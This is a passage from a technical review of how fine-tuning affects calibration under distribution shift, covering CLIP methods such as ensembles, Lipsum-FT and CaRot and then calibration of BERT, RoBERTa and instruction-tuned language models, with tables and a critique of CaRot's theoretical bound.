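| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

On ten of the eleven shifted sets, the ensemble was at least as accurate as the better of its two members. Mixing two different types of model also worked better than combining two of the same type. In a comparison on six datasets, the mixed ensemble averaged 76.5% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 68.8% for an ensemble of two standard models. An ensemble of two robust models reached 76.2%, but it was 2 points less accurate than the mixed ensemble on ID data.

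The CLIP models show how the ensemble can favour the right member without knowing that the data have shifted. These are their accuracies and average confidences after calibration on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot confidence | Fine-tuned accuracy | Fine-tuned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 68.1% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 64.2% | 71.5% | 75.5% |
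| ImageNet-R | 77.5% | 74.0% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2% | 53.2% | 40.5% | 50.6% |

The more accurate model on each set is usually also the more confident one, so it has more influence on the ensemble's average. On one satellite dataset, however, the robust model was 5 points more accurate under shift but 6 points less confident, and the ensemble still did slightly better than either model.

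Choosing the ensemble weights by accuracy on ID data works less well than weighting the models equally. Over the eleven natural shifts and three artificial ones, ensembles tuned this way averaged 72.1% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 73.1% for equal weights without calibration and 74.7% for equal weights after calibration. Weight averaging has the same problem.

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model, in which the two models' outputs are independent once the true class is known. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class $y$ given the outputs $a$ and $b$ is then

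$$P(y \mid a, b) \propto P(y \mid a)\,P(y \mid b)$$

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits. If two calibrated models each give "dog" a probability of 0.8 against "cat", the right combined probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. No other way of combining the two outputs makes fewer mistakes.

The argument requires both models to be calibrated on ID data. Otherwise the more overconfident one dominates, as it can when weights are averaged. If both models' logits become too large by the same factor under shift, their sum still ranks the classes in the same order. The argument also requires that the cues only the standard model relies on, such as a typical background, don't start pointing to the wrong class under shift. They may weaken or disappear. If they disappear, the standard model favors no class, and the robust model determines the ensemble's prediction. But if waterbirds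 now appear on land and landbirds on water, the background leads the standard model to favor the wrong class.

Results on three artificial datasets with reversed cues confirmed this limit. The standard models averaged 61% on them and the robust models 83%. The ensembles scored about 75%, based on the published averages, so a user would have done better with the robust model alone.

All of these results measure accuracy. Kumar and colleagues report calibration error for the two members but not for the ensemble. Even after calibration on ID data, the standard member had an average ECE of 11.3% on the fourteen shifted sets, and the robust member had 6.8%.

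Their figures do give a lower limit for the CLIP ensemble's ECE. When two models' probabilities are averaged, the highest value cannot exceed the average of their two highest values. The ensemble's average confidence on ImageNet is therefore at most 75.1%, the mean of its members' 68.1% and 82.1%, while its accuracy is 82.0%. Its ECE must be at least 0.069, although both members are almost perfectly calibrated there. On ImageNet-R, its confidence is at most 65.9% and its accuracy at least 77.5%, so its ECE is at least 0.116. The ensemble is underconfident because agreement between two models is stronger evidence than either prediction alone, and averaging probabilities does not account for this. In the example where both models give "dog" a probability of 0.8, averaging gives 0.8 instead of 0.94. Fitting another temperature, below 1, to the ensemble's output should remove much of this error.

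Adding the two models' logits produces overconfident predictions if the models make the same mistakes, because their agreement then adds little information. Kumar and colleagues found that averaging probabilities instead was somewhat more reliable for accuracy under shift.

The ensemble takes twice the computation of a single model for every image, but it can combine models with different architectures, whose weights cannot be averaged.

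### Lipsum-FT: keeping the link between images and text

Changing the training avoids the running cost of a second model, but it requires access to the training data and a new fine-tuning run. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, argue that fine-tuning weakens the connection between CLIP's image and text encoders. Their method adds a penalty whenever an image's similarity to a text changes. The texts are strings of random tokens, hence the reference to "lorem ipsum" filler text in the name. For an image $x$ and $M$ random texts $t_1, \dots, t_M$, the penalty is

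$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\langle g(t_m), f_\theta(x)\rangle - \langle g(t_m), f_{\theta_0}(x)\rangle\bigr)^2$$

Here $g$ is the frozen text encoder, $f_\theta$ is the image encoder during fine-tuning, and $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original image encoder. If an image's similarity score with a random text changes from 20 to 23, that text adds 9 to the sum. Random texts cover many directions in the embedding space, so the penalty also limits changes that would not show up in the scores for the ImageNet class names.

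Nam and colleagues first tested the feature distortion theory on CLIP, and one result contradicted it. They fine-tuned the model on photographs from the DomainNet dataset and tested it on the dataset's paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. Fine-tuning moved the features of these shifted images further than those of the photographs.

They compared Lipsum-FT with several other penalties on ViT-B/16, running each five times. These are averages over four ImageNet shifts (all of the usual five except ObjectNet) and the four DomainNet shifts:

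| Training | ImageNet shifts, accuracy | ImageNet shifts, ECE | DomainNet shifts, accuracy | DomainNet shifts, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.3% | 0.046 | 58.3% | 0.044 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.1% | 0.134 | 54.7% | 0.158 |
| Penalty on changed weights | 57.3% | 0.131 | 55.4% | 0.159 |
| Distillation from the zero-shot model | 59.6% | 0.073 | 56.3% | 0.111 |
| Lipsum-FT | 62.7% | 0.064 | 59.1% | 0.081 |

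Distillation trains a model to match both the labels and another model's probabilities, here those of the zero-shot CLIP. It removed most of the damage to calibration on the ImageNet shifts. It had a lower ECE than Lipsum-FT on three of the four sets, and its average ECE was higher only because of ImageNet-A. Lipsum-FT was clearly better on DomainNet. A penalty on the distance between old and new weights had almost no effect, perhaps because the strength that Nam and colleagues chose was too weak to keep the new weights close to the old ones.

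Weight averaging remains competitive with Lipsum-FT on accuracy. On DomainNet, averaging a standard fine-tuned model with the zero-shot one at $\alpha = 0.7$ gave 88.6% on the photographs and 59.4% on the shifted images, compared with 89.0% and 59.1% for Lipsum-FT.

For zero-shot ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Nam and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.019 and Oh and colleagues measured 0.057, so the two groups' ECEs are not comparable.

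### How CaRot works

CaRot (calibrated robust fine-tuning) is the method that Oh and colleagues developed themselves. It trains both of CLIP's encoders on a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{MCL}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{OC}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{SD}}$$

$L_{\text{MCL}}$ is the contrastive loss that FLYP also uses.

$L_{\text{OC}}$ is an orthogonality constraint on $W_v$, the matrix that produces the final image embedding:

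$$L_{\text{OC}} = \lVert W_v^\top W_v - I \rVert_F^2$$

The constraint is meant to keep the numbers in the embedding from duplicating each other. Its penalty is zero when the columns of $W_v$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Two columns of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9 carry nearly the same information, and they add 2 × 0.9², or 1.62, to the penalty.

$L_{\text{SD}}$ is self-distillation. A second copy of CLIP, the teacher, produces probabilities that the model in training, the student, should match. The teacher learns nothing by gradient descent. Every 500 steps, its weights $\psi$ move a little towards the student's weights $\theta$:

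$$\psi \leftarrow 0.9\,\psi + 0.1\,\theta$$

The teacher is therefore a moving average of the student's past weights. It starts as the zero-shot model, but after 25,000 steps, in which the teacher is updated 50 times, the zero-shot weights make up less than 1% of the average. By then, the teacher is roughly two epochs behind the student.

Self-distillation counteracts the growth of the logits by limiting how much confidence the loss rewards. With the teacher's probability $\tilde q$ for the correct text and the published loss weights, the loss for matching one image to the texts is lowest when the student's probability is

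$$p = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34\,\tilde q$$

If the teacher's confidence is 0.7, the student's loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.775. The teacher later adopts this higher confidence, which slowly raises the student's optimum. Self-distillation therefore delays overconfidence, but a long enough training run might still produce it.

The teacher's probabilities also differ from image to image. The teacher will usually be less confident about a dog in a batch with wolves than in one with aeroplanes, because the dog is harder to match. Label smoothing doesn't provide this information, since it lowers the target by the same amount for every image.

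### What each part of CaRot contributes

Oh and colleagues trained models with and without each part of CaRot to find out why it improves on FLYP, which uses the contrastive loss alone. They repeated the test with the cross-entropy loss used in standard fine-tuning.

| Added parts | Contrastive loss, shifted accuracy | Contrastive loss, shifted ECE | Cross-entropy, shifted accuracy | Cross-entropy, shifted ECE |
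|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 0.184 | 57.5% | 0.219 |
| Orthogonality constraint | 59.5% | 0.180 | 59.1% | 0.205 |
| Self-distillation | 62.3% | 0.077 | 60.7% | 0.170 |
| Both | 62.6% | 0.079 | 60.1% | 0.176 |

Self-distillation accounts for the whole gain in calibration. With the contrastive loss, it lowers ECE to 0.077 on its own, and adding the orthogonality constraint raises ECE very slightly. Self-distillation lowers ECE by only 0.049 with cross-entropy, compared with 0.106 with the contrastive loss, possibly because the cross-entropy model has a separate final layer whose weights can grow.

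Label smoothing, used in place of self-distillation, helped less, with an ECE of 0.126 on shifted data and accuracy still at 59.6%. The two models had almost identical ECEs on ImageNet (0.048 and 0.047), so a test on ID data would not have revealed the difference under shift.

The strength of the self-distillation has opposite effects on the two kinds of data:

| Weight of self-distillation | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
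|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 0.065 | 59.5% | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 83.1% | 0.048 | 61.4% | 0.138 |
| 1.0 | 83.2% | 0.039 | 62.2% | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 83.1% | 0.047 | 62.6% | 0.079 |
| 2.0 | 82.7% | 0.063 | 62.5% | 0.078 |

Raising the weight above 1 worsens calibration on ImageNet but keeps improving it on shifted data. This is probably because the model becomes underconfident on ImageNet, which offsets some of the overconfidence that shift produces. A user who chose the weight with the lowest ECE on ImageNet would have picked 1.0 and had an ECE of 0.100 under shift.

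The temperature-scaling results support this explanation. Fitting a temperature on ImageNet lowered CaRot's ECE there from 0.047 to 0.040 but raised its mean ECE on the shifted sets from 0.079 to 0.093. ECE rose on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, where the model was probably overconfident, and fell on ImageNet-R. A temperature below 1 would produce this pattern because it raises confidence everywhere.

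After temperature scaling, CaRot's lead in calibration is small:

| Training | Shifted ECE, before | Shifted ECE, after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.219 | 0.126 |
| LP-FT | 0.147 | 0.098 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| CaRot | 0.079 | 0.093 |

Most of the difference in calibration between CaRot and LP-FT was therefore in the general level of confidence, which a temperature can also adjust. CaRot is still more accurate, at 62.6% compared with 59.9%. It is also more convenient, since it reaches its low ECE without a fitted temperature and, according to its own reported figures, works best without one.

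CaRot also had lower calibration error than the other fine-tuning methods on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C, with smaller gains for fine-grained damage such as JPEG compression. On the larger ViT-L/14, it nearly matched the zero-shot model's shifted ECE (0.074 compared with 0.071) and was 3 points more accurate. It did much worse on ResNet-50, where its shifted ECE was 0.171, compared with 0.096 for the zero-shot model and 0.213 for FLYP. The 0.171 is doubtful, because the detailed table lists the same value for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, and its five figures average 0.211.

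### The theorem behind CaRot

Oh and colleagues derived CaRot from a theorem that appears to guarantee good calibration under shift. For a classifier $h$ with two classes, it states that, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{(a term for limited data)}$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is the average squared difference between the classifier's probability and that of an ideal calibrated predictor. $\Delta$ is the lowest total error any single classifier could reach on both kinds of data. The fraction contains the number of features $d$ and the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ of their covariance matrix, with each feature scaled to a variance of 1. A small $\sigma_{\min}$ means some features are nearly redundant. In CaRot, self-distillation is meant to reduce the first term, and the orthogonality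 constraint is meant to reduce the second.

The bound is too weak to guarantee anything. Scaling every feature to a variance of 1 puts a 1 in each of the matrix's $d$ diagonal entries. Its singular values then average 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and the fraction is at least $d$. CLIP's ViT-B/16 has 512 features, which makes the right-hand side at least 512. The left-hand side is an average squared difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the inequality holds for every classifier. It would do so even with a single feature, where the fraction would be 1. A second inequality in the theorem, for classification error, has the same right-hand side, and its left-hand side cannot exceed 1 either.

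The weakness comes from the step of the proof where Oh and colleagues need to bound the difference between an error on shifted data and an error on ID data. They replace this difference with the ratio of the two errors, which an earlier result bounds. But the difference is at most 1, and the ratio of the larger error to the smaller is at least 1, so bounding the ratio gives no useful bound on the difference.

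Another step wrongly applies the triangle inequality to squared errors. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to 0.5. The conclusion still holds because the right-hand side is so large.

The paper's appendix describes the bound as one that "seems quite loose" for models with many features, but cites the experiments as support for the method. It also lists conditions under which the bound would be exact. One requires the shifted error to equal $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}^2/(\varepsilon_{\text{ID}} - 1)$, which is negative for any ID error between 0 and 1, so the condition cannot be met.

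Even if a bound is useless as a guarantee, the quantities in it can still matter. Oh and colleagues tested whether they do on synthetic data with 1,000 features, some of which changed between training and testing. Among 111 small networks, those with lower ID calibration error and larger $\sigma_{\min}$ tended to have lower errors under shift. The best network with the orthogonality constraint had an ECE of 0.178 under shift, compared with 0.248 for the best network with no added term.

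The CLIP experiments do not confirm the role of $\sigma_{\min}$. The orthogonality constraint raised the smallest singular values as intended but hardly changed calibration. Oh and colleagues also tried a penalty that directly maximises $\sigma_{\min}$. Combined with self-distillation, it gave a shifted ECE of 0.0770, compared with 0.0772 for self-distillation alone. The comparison with label smoothing showed that ID calibration is not a reliable guide to calibration under shift either. Only its measured results support CaRot, and those come from self-distillation.

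### Newer methods on the same test sets

CaRot is now a standard baseline for newer methods of fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights. *TRACER* (2026) evaluates accuracy and calibration on the same five shifted sets. On four of those sets, it reports a mean accuracy of 64.0% for CaRot over three training runs, the same as Oh and colleagues found, so CaRot's accuracy does not depend on a lucky run. *StarFT* (2025) took models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested them on four other object datasets, where CaRot averaged 86.5% and standard fine-tuning 83.1%. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) penalizes changes in the model's outputs and reports higher accuracy under shift than both Lipsum-FT and CaRot.

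*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of CLIP's internal structure fine-tuning preserves. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding down into a few recognisable features, such as "ladder" or "red paint". After standard fine-tuning, only 19% of the original features were still active, compared with 43% after weight averaging. A simple penalty on changes to the image embedding kept 67% active and, according to Morelli and colleagues, recovered most of the robustness in accuracy. Their own method also discourages the use of features that were inactive in the zero-shot model. Like Lipsum-FT, it limits changes in what the encoder computes rather than in its weights, so it may protect calibration too, but the accuracy results are not enough to tell whether it does.

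Prompt tuning offers more direct evidence on calibration. *M-PFT* (2026), which adds an angular margin to prompt tuning, reports an average ECE of 2.03% across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, compared with 3.92% for the zero-shot model and 3.00% for ordinary prompt tuning. The tuned model was better calibrated under shift than the model it started from. None of the full fine-tuning methods tested by Oh and colleagues achieved this on average. Some of the paper's figures are identical for trained and new classes, as in the tables by Sharifdeen and colleagues, so its separate results for the two groups are unreliable.

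Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt separately for each test image, without labels, and can make calibration considerably worse. *O-TPT* (2025) measured an average ECE of 12.0% on the ImageNet variants for the basic method with ViT-B/16. Its own version, which keeps the text embeddings of different classes closer to right angles, lowered this to 4.88%, roughly the same as the 4.78% that Murugesan and colleagues measured for zero-shot CLIP on four such sets. With a ResNet-50, the ECE fell from 16.7% to 9.69%, still above the zero-shot model's 7.18%.

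## Whether the same pattern holds in language models

Language models follow much of the same pattern as CLIP. They are usually well calibrated after pretraining, and further training makes them overconfident. Averaging the weights from before and after that training recovered part of the lost calibration in one large study but did not help in another. Only the studies of text classifiers, from 2020 and 2023, tested models on shifted data in the sense used so far. Studies of newer generative models mostly use standard benchmarks, which have no in-distribution counterpart to compare with.

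### Fine-tuned text classifiers

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from the late 2010s, small by today's standards, that learned by filling in missing words in large collections of text. Developers turn them into classifiers by adding a final layer and fine-tuning the whole network on labelled examples, much as in standard fine-tuning of CLIP.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, did this for three tasks, each with a shifted test set:

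- Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data were SNLI, and the shifted set was MNLI, which covers other kinds of text.
- Deciding whether two sentences mean the same. The models trained on questions from the website Quora and then judged tweets.
- Choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a described situation. The models trained on SWAG, and the shifted set was HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit weaknesses of pretrained models.

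For comparison, they trained two older networks, DA and ESIM, which start from pretrained word vectors but learn everything else from the task. These are the results on the shifted sets, in per cent:

| Model | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE | Tweets accuracy | Tweets ECE | HellaSWAG accuracy | HellaSWAG ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 57.1 | 8.8 | 83.4 | 9.8 | 32.5 | 40.4 |
| ESIM | 60.9 | 12.8 | 84.0 | 8.4 | 32.1 | 19.6 |
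| BERT | 73.5 | 7.0 | 87.6 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 78.8 | 3.6 | 86.7 | 9.6 | 41.7 | 11.9 |

On in-distribution data, the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa was between 1.8% and 2.7%.

Pretraining brought no clear benefit on tweets. On MNLI, RoBERTa was 18 points more accurate than ESIM, which could explain its lower ECE. HellaSWAG gives better evidence that pretraining improves calibration, because BERT's ECE was 7 points lower than ESIM's although its accuracy was only 2 points higher. The pretrained models also had a different architecture and at least 25 times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

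Temperature scaling on in-distribution data reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 3.6% to 1.5% on MNLI, but only from 11.9% to 11.2% on HellaSWAG. The temperature fitted on SWAG was 1.10, while the optimal temperature for HellaSWAG was 2.77. Label smoothing lowered the ECE on HellaSWAG to 2.1%, but raised it on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. The smoothed model was probably underconfident on SWAG, and the shift cancelled that error, as it did for some image classifiers.

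### What RoBERTa loses in fine-tuning

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, measured RoBERTa's calibration before fine-tuning, on its pretraining task of predicting hidden words. They hid 15% of the words and compared the model's confidence in its best guess for each gap with how often the guess was right. The ECE was 3.9% on Wikipedia text, which was part of the pretraining data. On the six datasets that Desai and Durrett used, it ranged from 2.7% to 7.5% and was highest on tweets. Hiding half of the words raised the ECE by only 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

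They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Quora questions and tracked its confidence during training. Confidence rose on both the Quora questions and tweets, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on tweets, where the final ECE was 10.1%, compared with 2.4% on Quora. Confidence rose even on Wikipedia passages unrelated to the task, reaching nearly 100% after three epochs. Those passages have no correct label, so this result is closer to novel-class detection than to calibration.

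He and colleagues blame the loss of pretrained features, in line with the work on feature distortion in image models. But filling in words and comparing questions are different tasks. CLIP can classify the same images before and after fine-tuning, whereas RoBERTa cannot compare questions until it is fine-tuned. These experiments therefore cannot show how much fine-tuning worsened calibration on any one task.

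A better test is whether keeping the pretrained features improves calibration. He and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with several methods that limit how far the model can change:

- Adapters and LoRA freeze the pretrained weights. Adapters add small trainable layers, and LoRA learns a correction to the attention weights that has few free parameters.
- Pretrained weight decay penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones.
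- Mixout resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values at each training step.
- Joint learning, their own method, makes the model go on filling in words while it learns to classify.

The strongest version of joint learning uses Wikipedia text and trains the model to match the word probabilities of the original RoBERTa. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha_{\text{mlm}}\, \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) + \beta \lVert f(x) \rVert$$

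where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and the second term measures how far the model's word probabilities $p$ have moved from the original ones, $p_0$. The third term keeps the features $f(x)$ of the training examples small.

This table gives the ECE, as a percentage, on the three shifted sets. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, comes from earlier work and makes no special use of the pretrained model.

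| Method | MNLI | Tweets | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Adapters | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| LoRA | 1.7 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Pretrained weight decay | 0.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Mixout | 1.1 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Mixup | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Joint learning | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Joint learning with label smoothing | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Nearly every method that preserves pretrained features lowered the ECE, and joint learning did so while losing no more than about half a point of accuracy under shift. But freezing the pretrained weights was not enough to improve calibration, since adapters were no better calibrated than full fine-tuning when averaged over the three sets. Similarly, prompt tuning can damage CLIP's calibration even though the pretrained weights stay fixed.

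The results do not prove that preserved features are the cause. Mixup did about as well as joint learning on average. On HellaSWAG, most of the improvement from joint learning came with label smoothing, which Desai and Durrett had already found to work there on its own. The penalty on large features may also directly limit how much the logits grow. The best evidence for preserved features comes from the tweets, where label smoothing alone left RoBERTa's ECE at 8.9%, while joint learning without it reached 1.3%.

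### Multiple-choice questions as classification

A generative language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and has no fixed set of classes. Researchers can use it as a classifier by prompting it to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. The model's probabilities for A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to 1, then serve as class probabilities.

Developers release many language models in two versions. The base model is trained only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests. This further training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

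Base language models are much better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options. The ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the instruction-tuned ones. Accuracy changed by at most 3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90% after instruction tuning.

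Earlier studies had found the same problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model was very poorly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several evaluations. It warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no temperature can correct. For zero-shot CLIP, a single temperature also worked across many datasets.

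More recent models may have reached that point. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning raised the ECE in most model families, though not in Mistral's. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling cannot help such a model, because its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. That is true if right answers no longer tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. But if the model gives 0.9999 to answers that are usually right and 0.99 to answers that are often wrong, a high temperature can still widen the gap between those probabilities.

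Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and were as extreme as the instruction-tuned models. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models compared several options in their reasoning and largely kept the calibration of the base models. The developers do not publish enough about how they train these models to explain this difference.

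None of these studies used shifted test data. Their questions differ from the instruction-tuning text, but there is no in-distribution set of the same task for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the overconfidence comes from shift.

The cause of the overconfidence may also differ from that in CLIP. Cross-entropy rewards a model for giving the true probabilities, but a reward for correct answers does not. Suppose a model can tell that A is right for 70% of questions like the one it is given, and B for the other 30%. Always answering A gets 70% right, while answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gets only 58% right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even if the model has not become more confident in any other sense. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a similar argument and concludes that poor calibration after instruction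 tuning is unsurprising, because output probabilities need not express confidence.

### Averaging base and instruction-tuned weights

Hu and colleagues tested the closest equivalent of weight interpolation in language models by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version at nine values of the mixing coefficient. Their main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but both methods gave almost the same results. The table shows the straight-line results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3. The last column is the accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit.

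| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 44.0% | 0.126 | 26.4% |
| 0.4 | 44.2% | 0.221 | 41.4% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.312 | 49.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.2% | 0.395 | 67.7% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.431 | 75.1% |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% |

As with CLIP, the averaged model can be more accurate than both originals. At $\alpha = 0.4$ it also recovers 61% of the lost calibration, close to the 67% that Oh and colleagues measured for standard fine-tuning of CLIP under shift. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, about six sevenths of the improvement comes from lower average confidence, which falls from 93% at $\alpha = 1$ to 66% at $\alpha = 0.4$. In CLIP, however, at least half of the improvement came from higher accuracy.

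The averaged model is never as well calibrated as the base model. ECE rises almost in proportion to $\alpha$, so no value is unusually well calibrated for its distance from the base model. A user has to decide how much calibration to give up for the abilities that instruction tuning adds, and staying closer to the base model loses many of those abilities. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the model follows only about half as many instructions as the tuned model. Its score on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model avoids toxic text, falls from the tuned model's 86.4 to 43.3, almost the same as the base model's 43.2.

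Llama-3.1-8B seems to offer a much better trade-off between accuracy and calibration. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it matches the instruction-tuned model's 37.7% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but its ECE is 0.064 instead of 0.191, close to the base model's 0.059. Nearly all of the damage to calibration would then occur in the last tenth of the path. IFEval accuracy changes just as abruptly, from 39.2% at $\alpha = 0.9$ to 73.0% at $\alpha = 1$, and several Gemma and Qwen models show smaller jumps over the same interval. Such a jump is odd, since the weights change no more in the last step than in any other. It could occur if the instruction-tuned model was prompted in a different format from the averaged models, in which case part of the apparent recovery would not come from averaging.

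The accuracy gain from averaging grew with model size. For Gemma-3, the best averaged model beat the instruction-tuned one by about 1 point at 4 billion parameters and by more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion. Hu and colleagues recommend a default of $\alpha = 0.5$, the same value Wortsman and colleagues suggest for CLIP.

Hu and colleagues prefer averaging to temperature scaling because a temperature cannot raise accuracy and needs labelled data for each task. The first point is right, but the second conflicts with the 2022 result, in which one temperature served several tasks. Hu and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of the two methods, and because all their tests use standard benchmarks, they do not show whether averaging restores calibration under shift.

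### Confidence that a model states in words

One can also ask a language model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that for several strong RLHF models, this stated confidence was often better calibrated than the model's probabilities. In 2026, Müller and colleagues found that on long scientific answers, most models gave one of a few high numbers whether or not they were right, though the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. The earlier result therefore does not carry over to long answers from newer models.

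Müller and colleagues got better results by asking the same question ten times and using the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If seven of ten attempts end in B, the confidence in B is 0.7, even if the model assigns B a probability of 0.99 at the end of each attempt. These confidences were well calibrated across models and datasets, but the method took ten times as much compute.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, used stated confidence to measure what further fine-tuning does to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that had already gone through instruction tuning. Their method, FINCH, takes smaller steps when the training loss is high:

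$$\eta_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_i}}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, $L_i$ is the loss on the current batch and $\kappa$ is a constant. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. The formula comes from a bound on how much one step can worsen the model's performance on old tasks. The bound's main term is proportional to $\eta_i\sqrt{L_i}$, and the schedule keeps that term constant.

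The researchers fine-tuned the model on one of three tasks, then asked it to answer questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and to give its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows the change in the Brier score, multiplied by 100. A positive number means the score got worse.

| Fine-tuning task | Standard | FINCH | Weight averaging (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
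| Facts about fictional authors | +14.7 | +9.1 | +17.5 |
| Chemistry questions | +1.4 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Instructions in Galician | +6.2 | +3.3 | +6.7 |

(On Galician, standard fine-tuning has the same three reliability scores as another method in the paper, so one of those rows may be a mistake.)

FINCH did better than standard fine-tuning on two tasks and slightly worse on the third. However, the Brier score gets worse when a model makes more mistakes, even if its calibration doesn't change. After training on the fictional authors, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points with standard fine-tuning and by 2.6 points with FINCH. If a model gave every answer 100% confidence, its Brier score would rise by exactly as much as its accuracy fell, so lost accuracy could explain nearly all of the 14.7-point rise with standard fine-tuning, but not most of the 9.1-point rise with FINCH. FINCH's advantage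 may therefore come from preserving the model's knowledge rather than its calibration. TruthfulQA is also a separate task rather than a shifted version of any of the three fine-tuning tasks.

Weight averaging also failed to preserve accuracy when the model was fine-tuned on the fictional authors. The averaged model lost 19.9 points on TruthfulQA, more than the standard fine-tuned model, although averaging with the original weights should bring a model closer to its starting point. This may be because Prashant and colleagues chose, for each method, the training settings that did best on the new task. An averaged model keeps only half of the change made in fine-tuning, so it can recall the new facts only if that change was large. Choosing settings this way could therefore have favoured a high learning rate that did more damage elsewhere.
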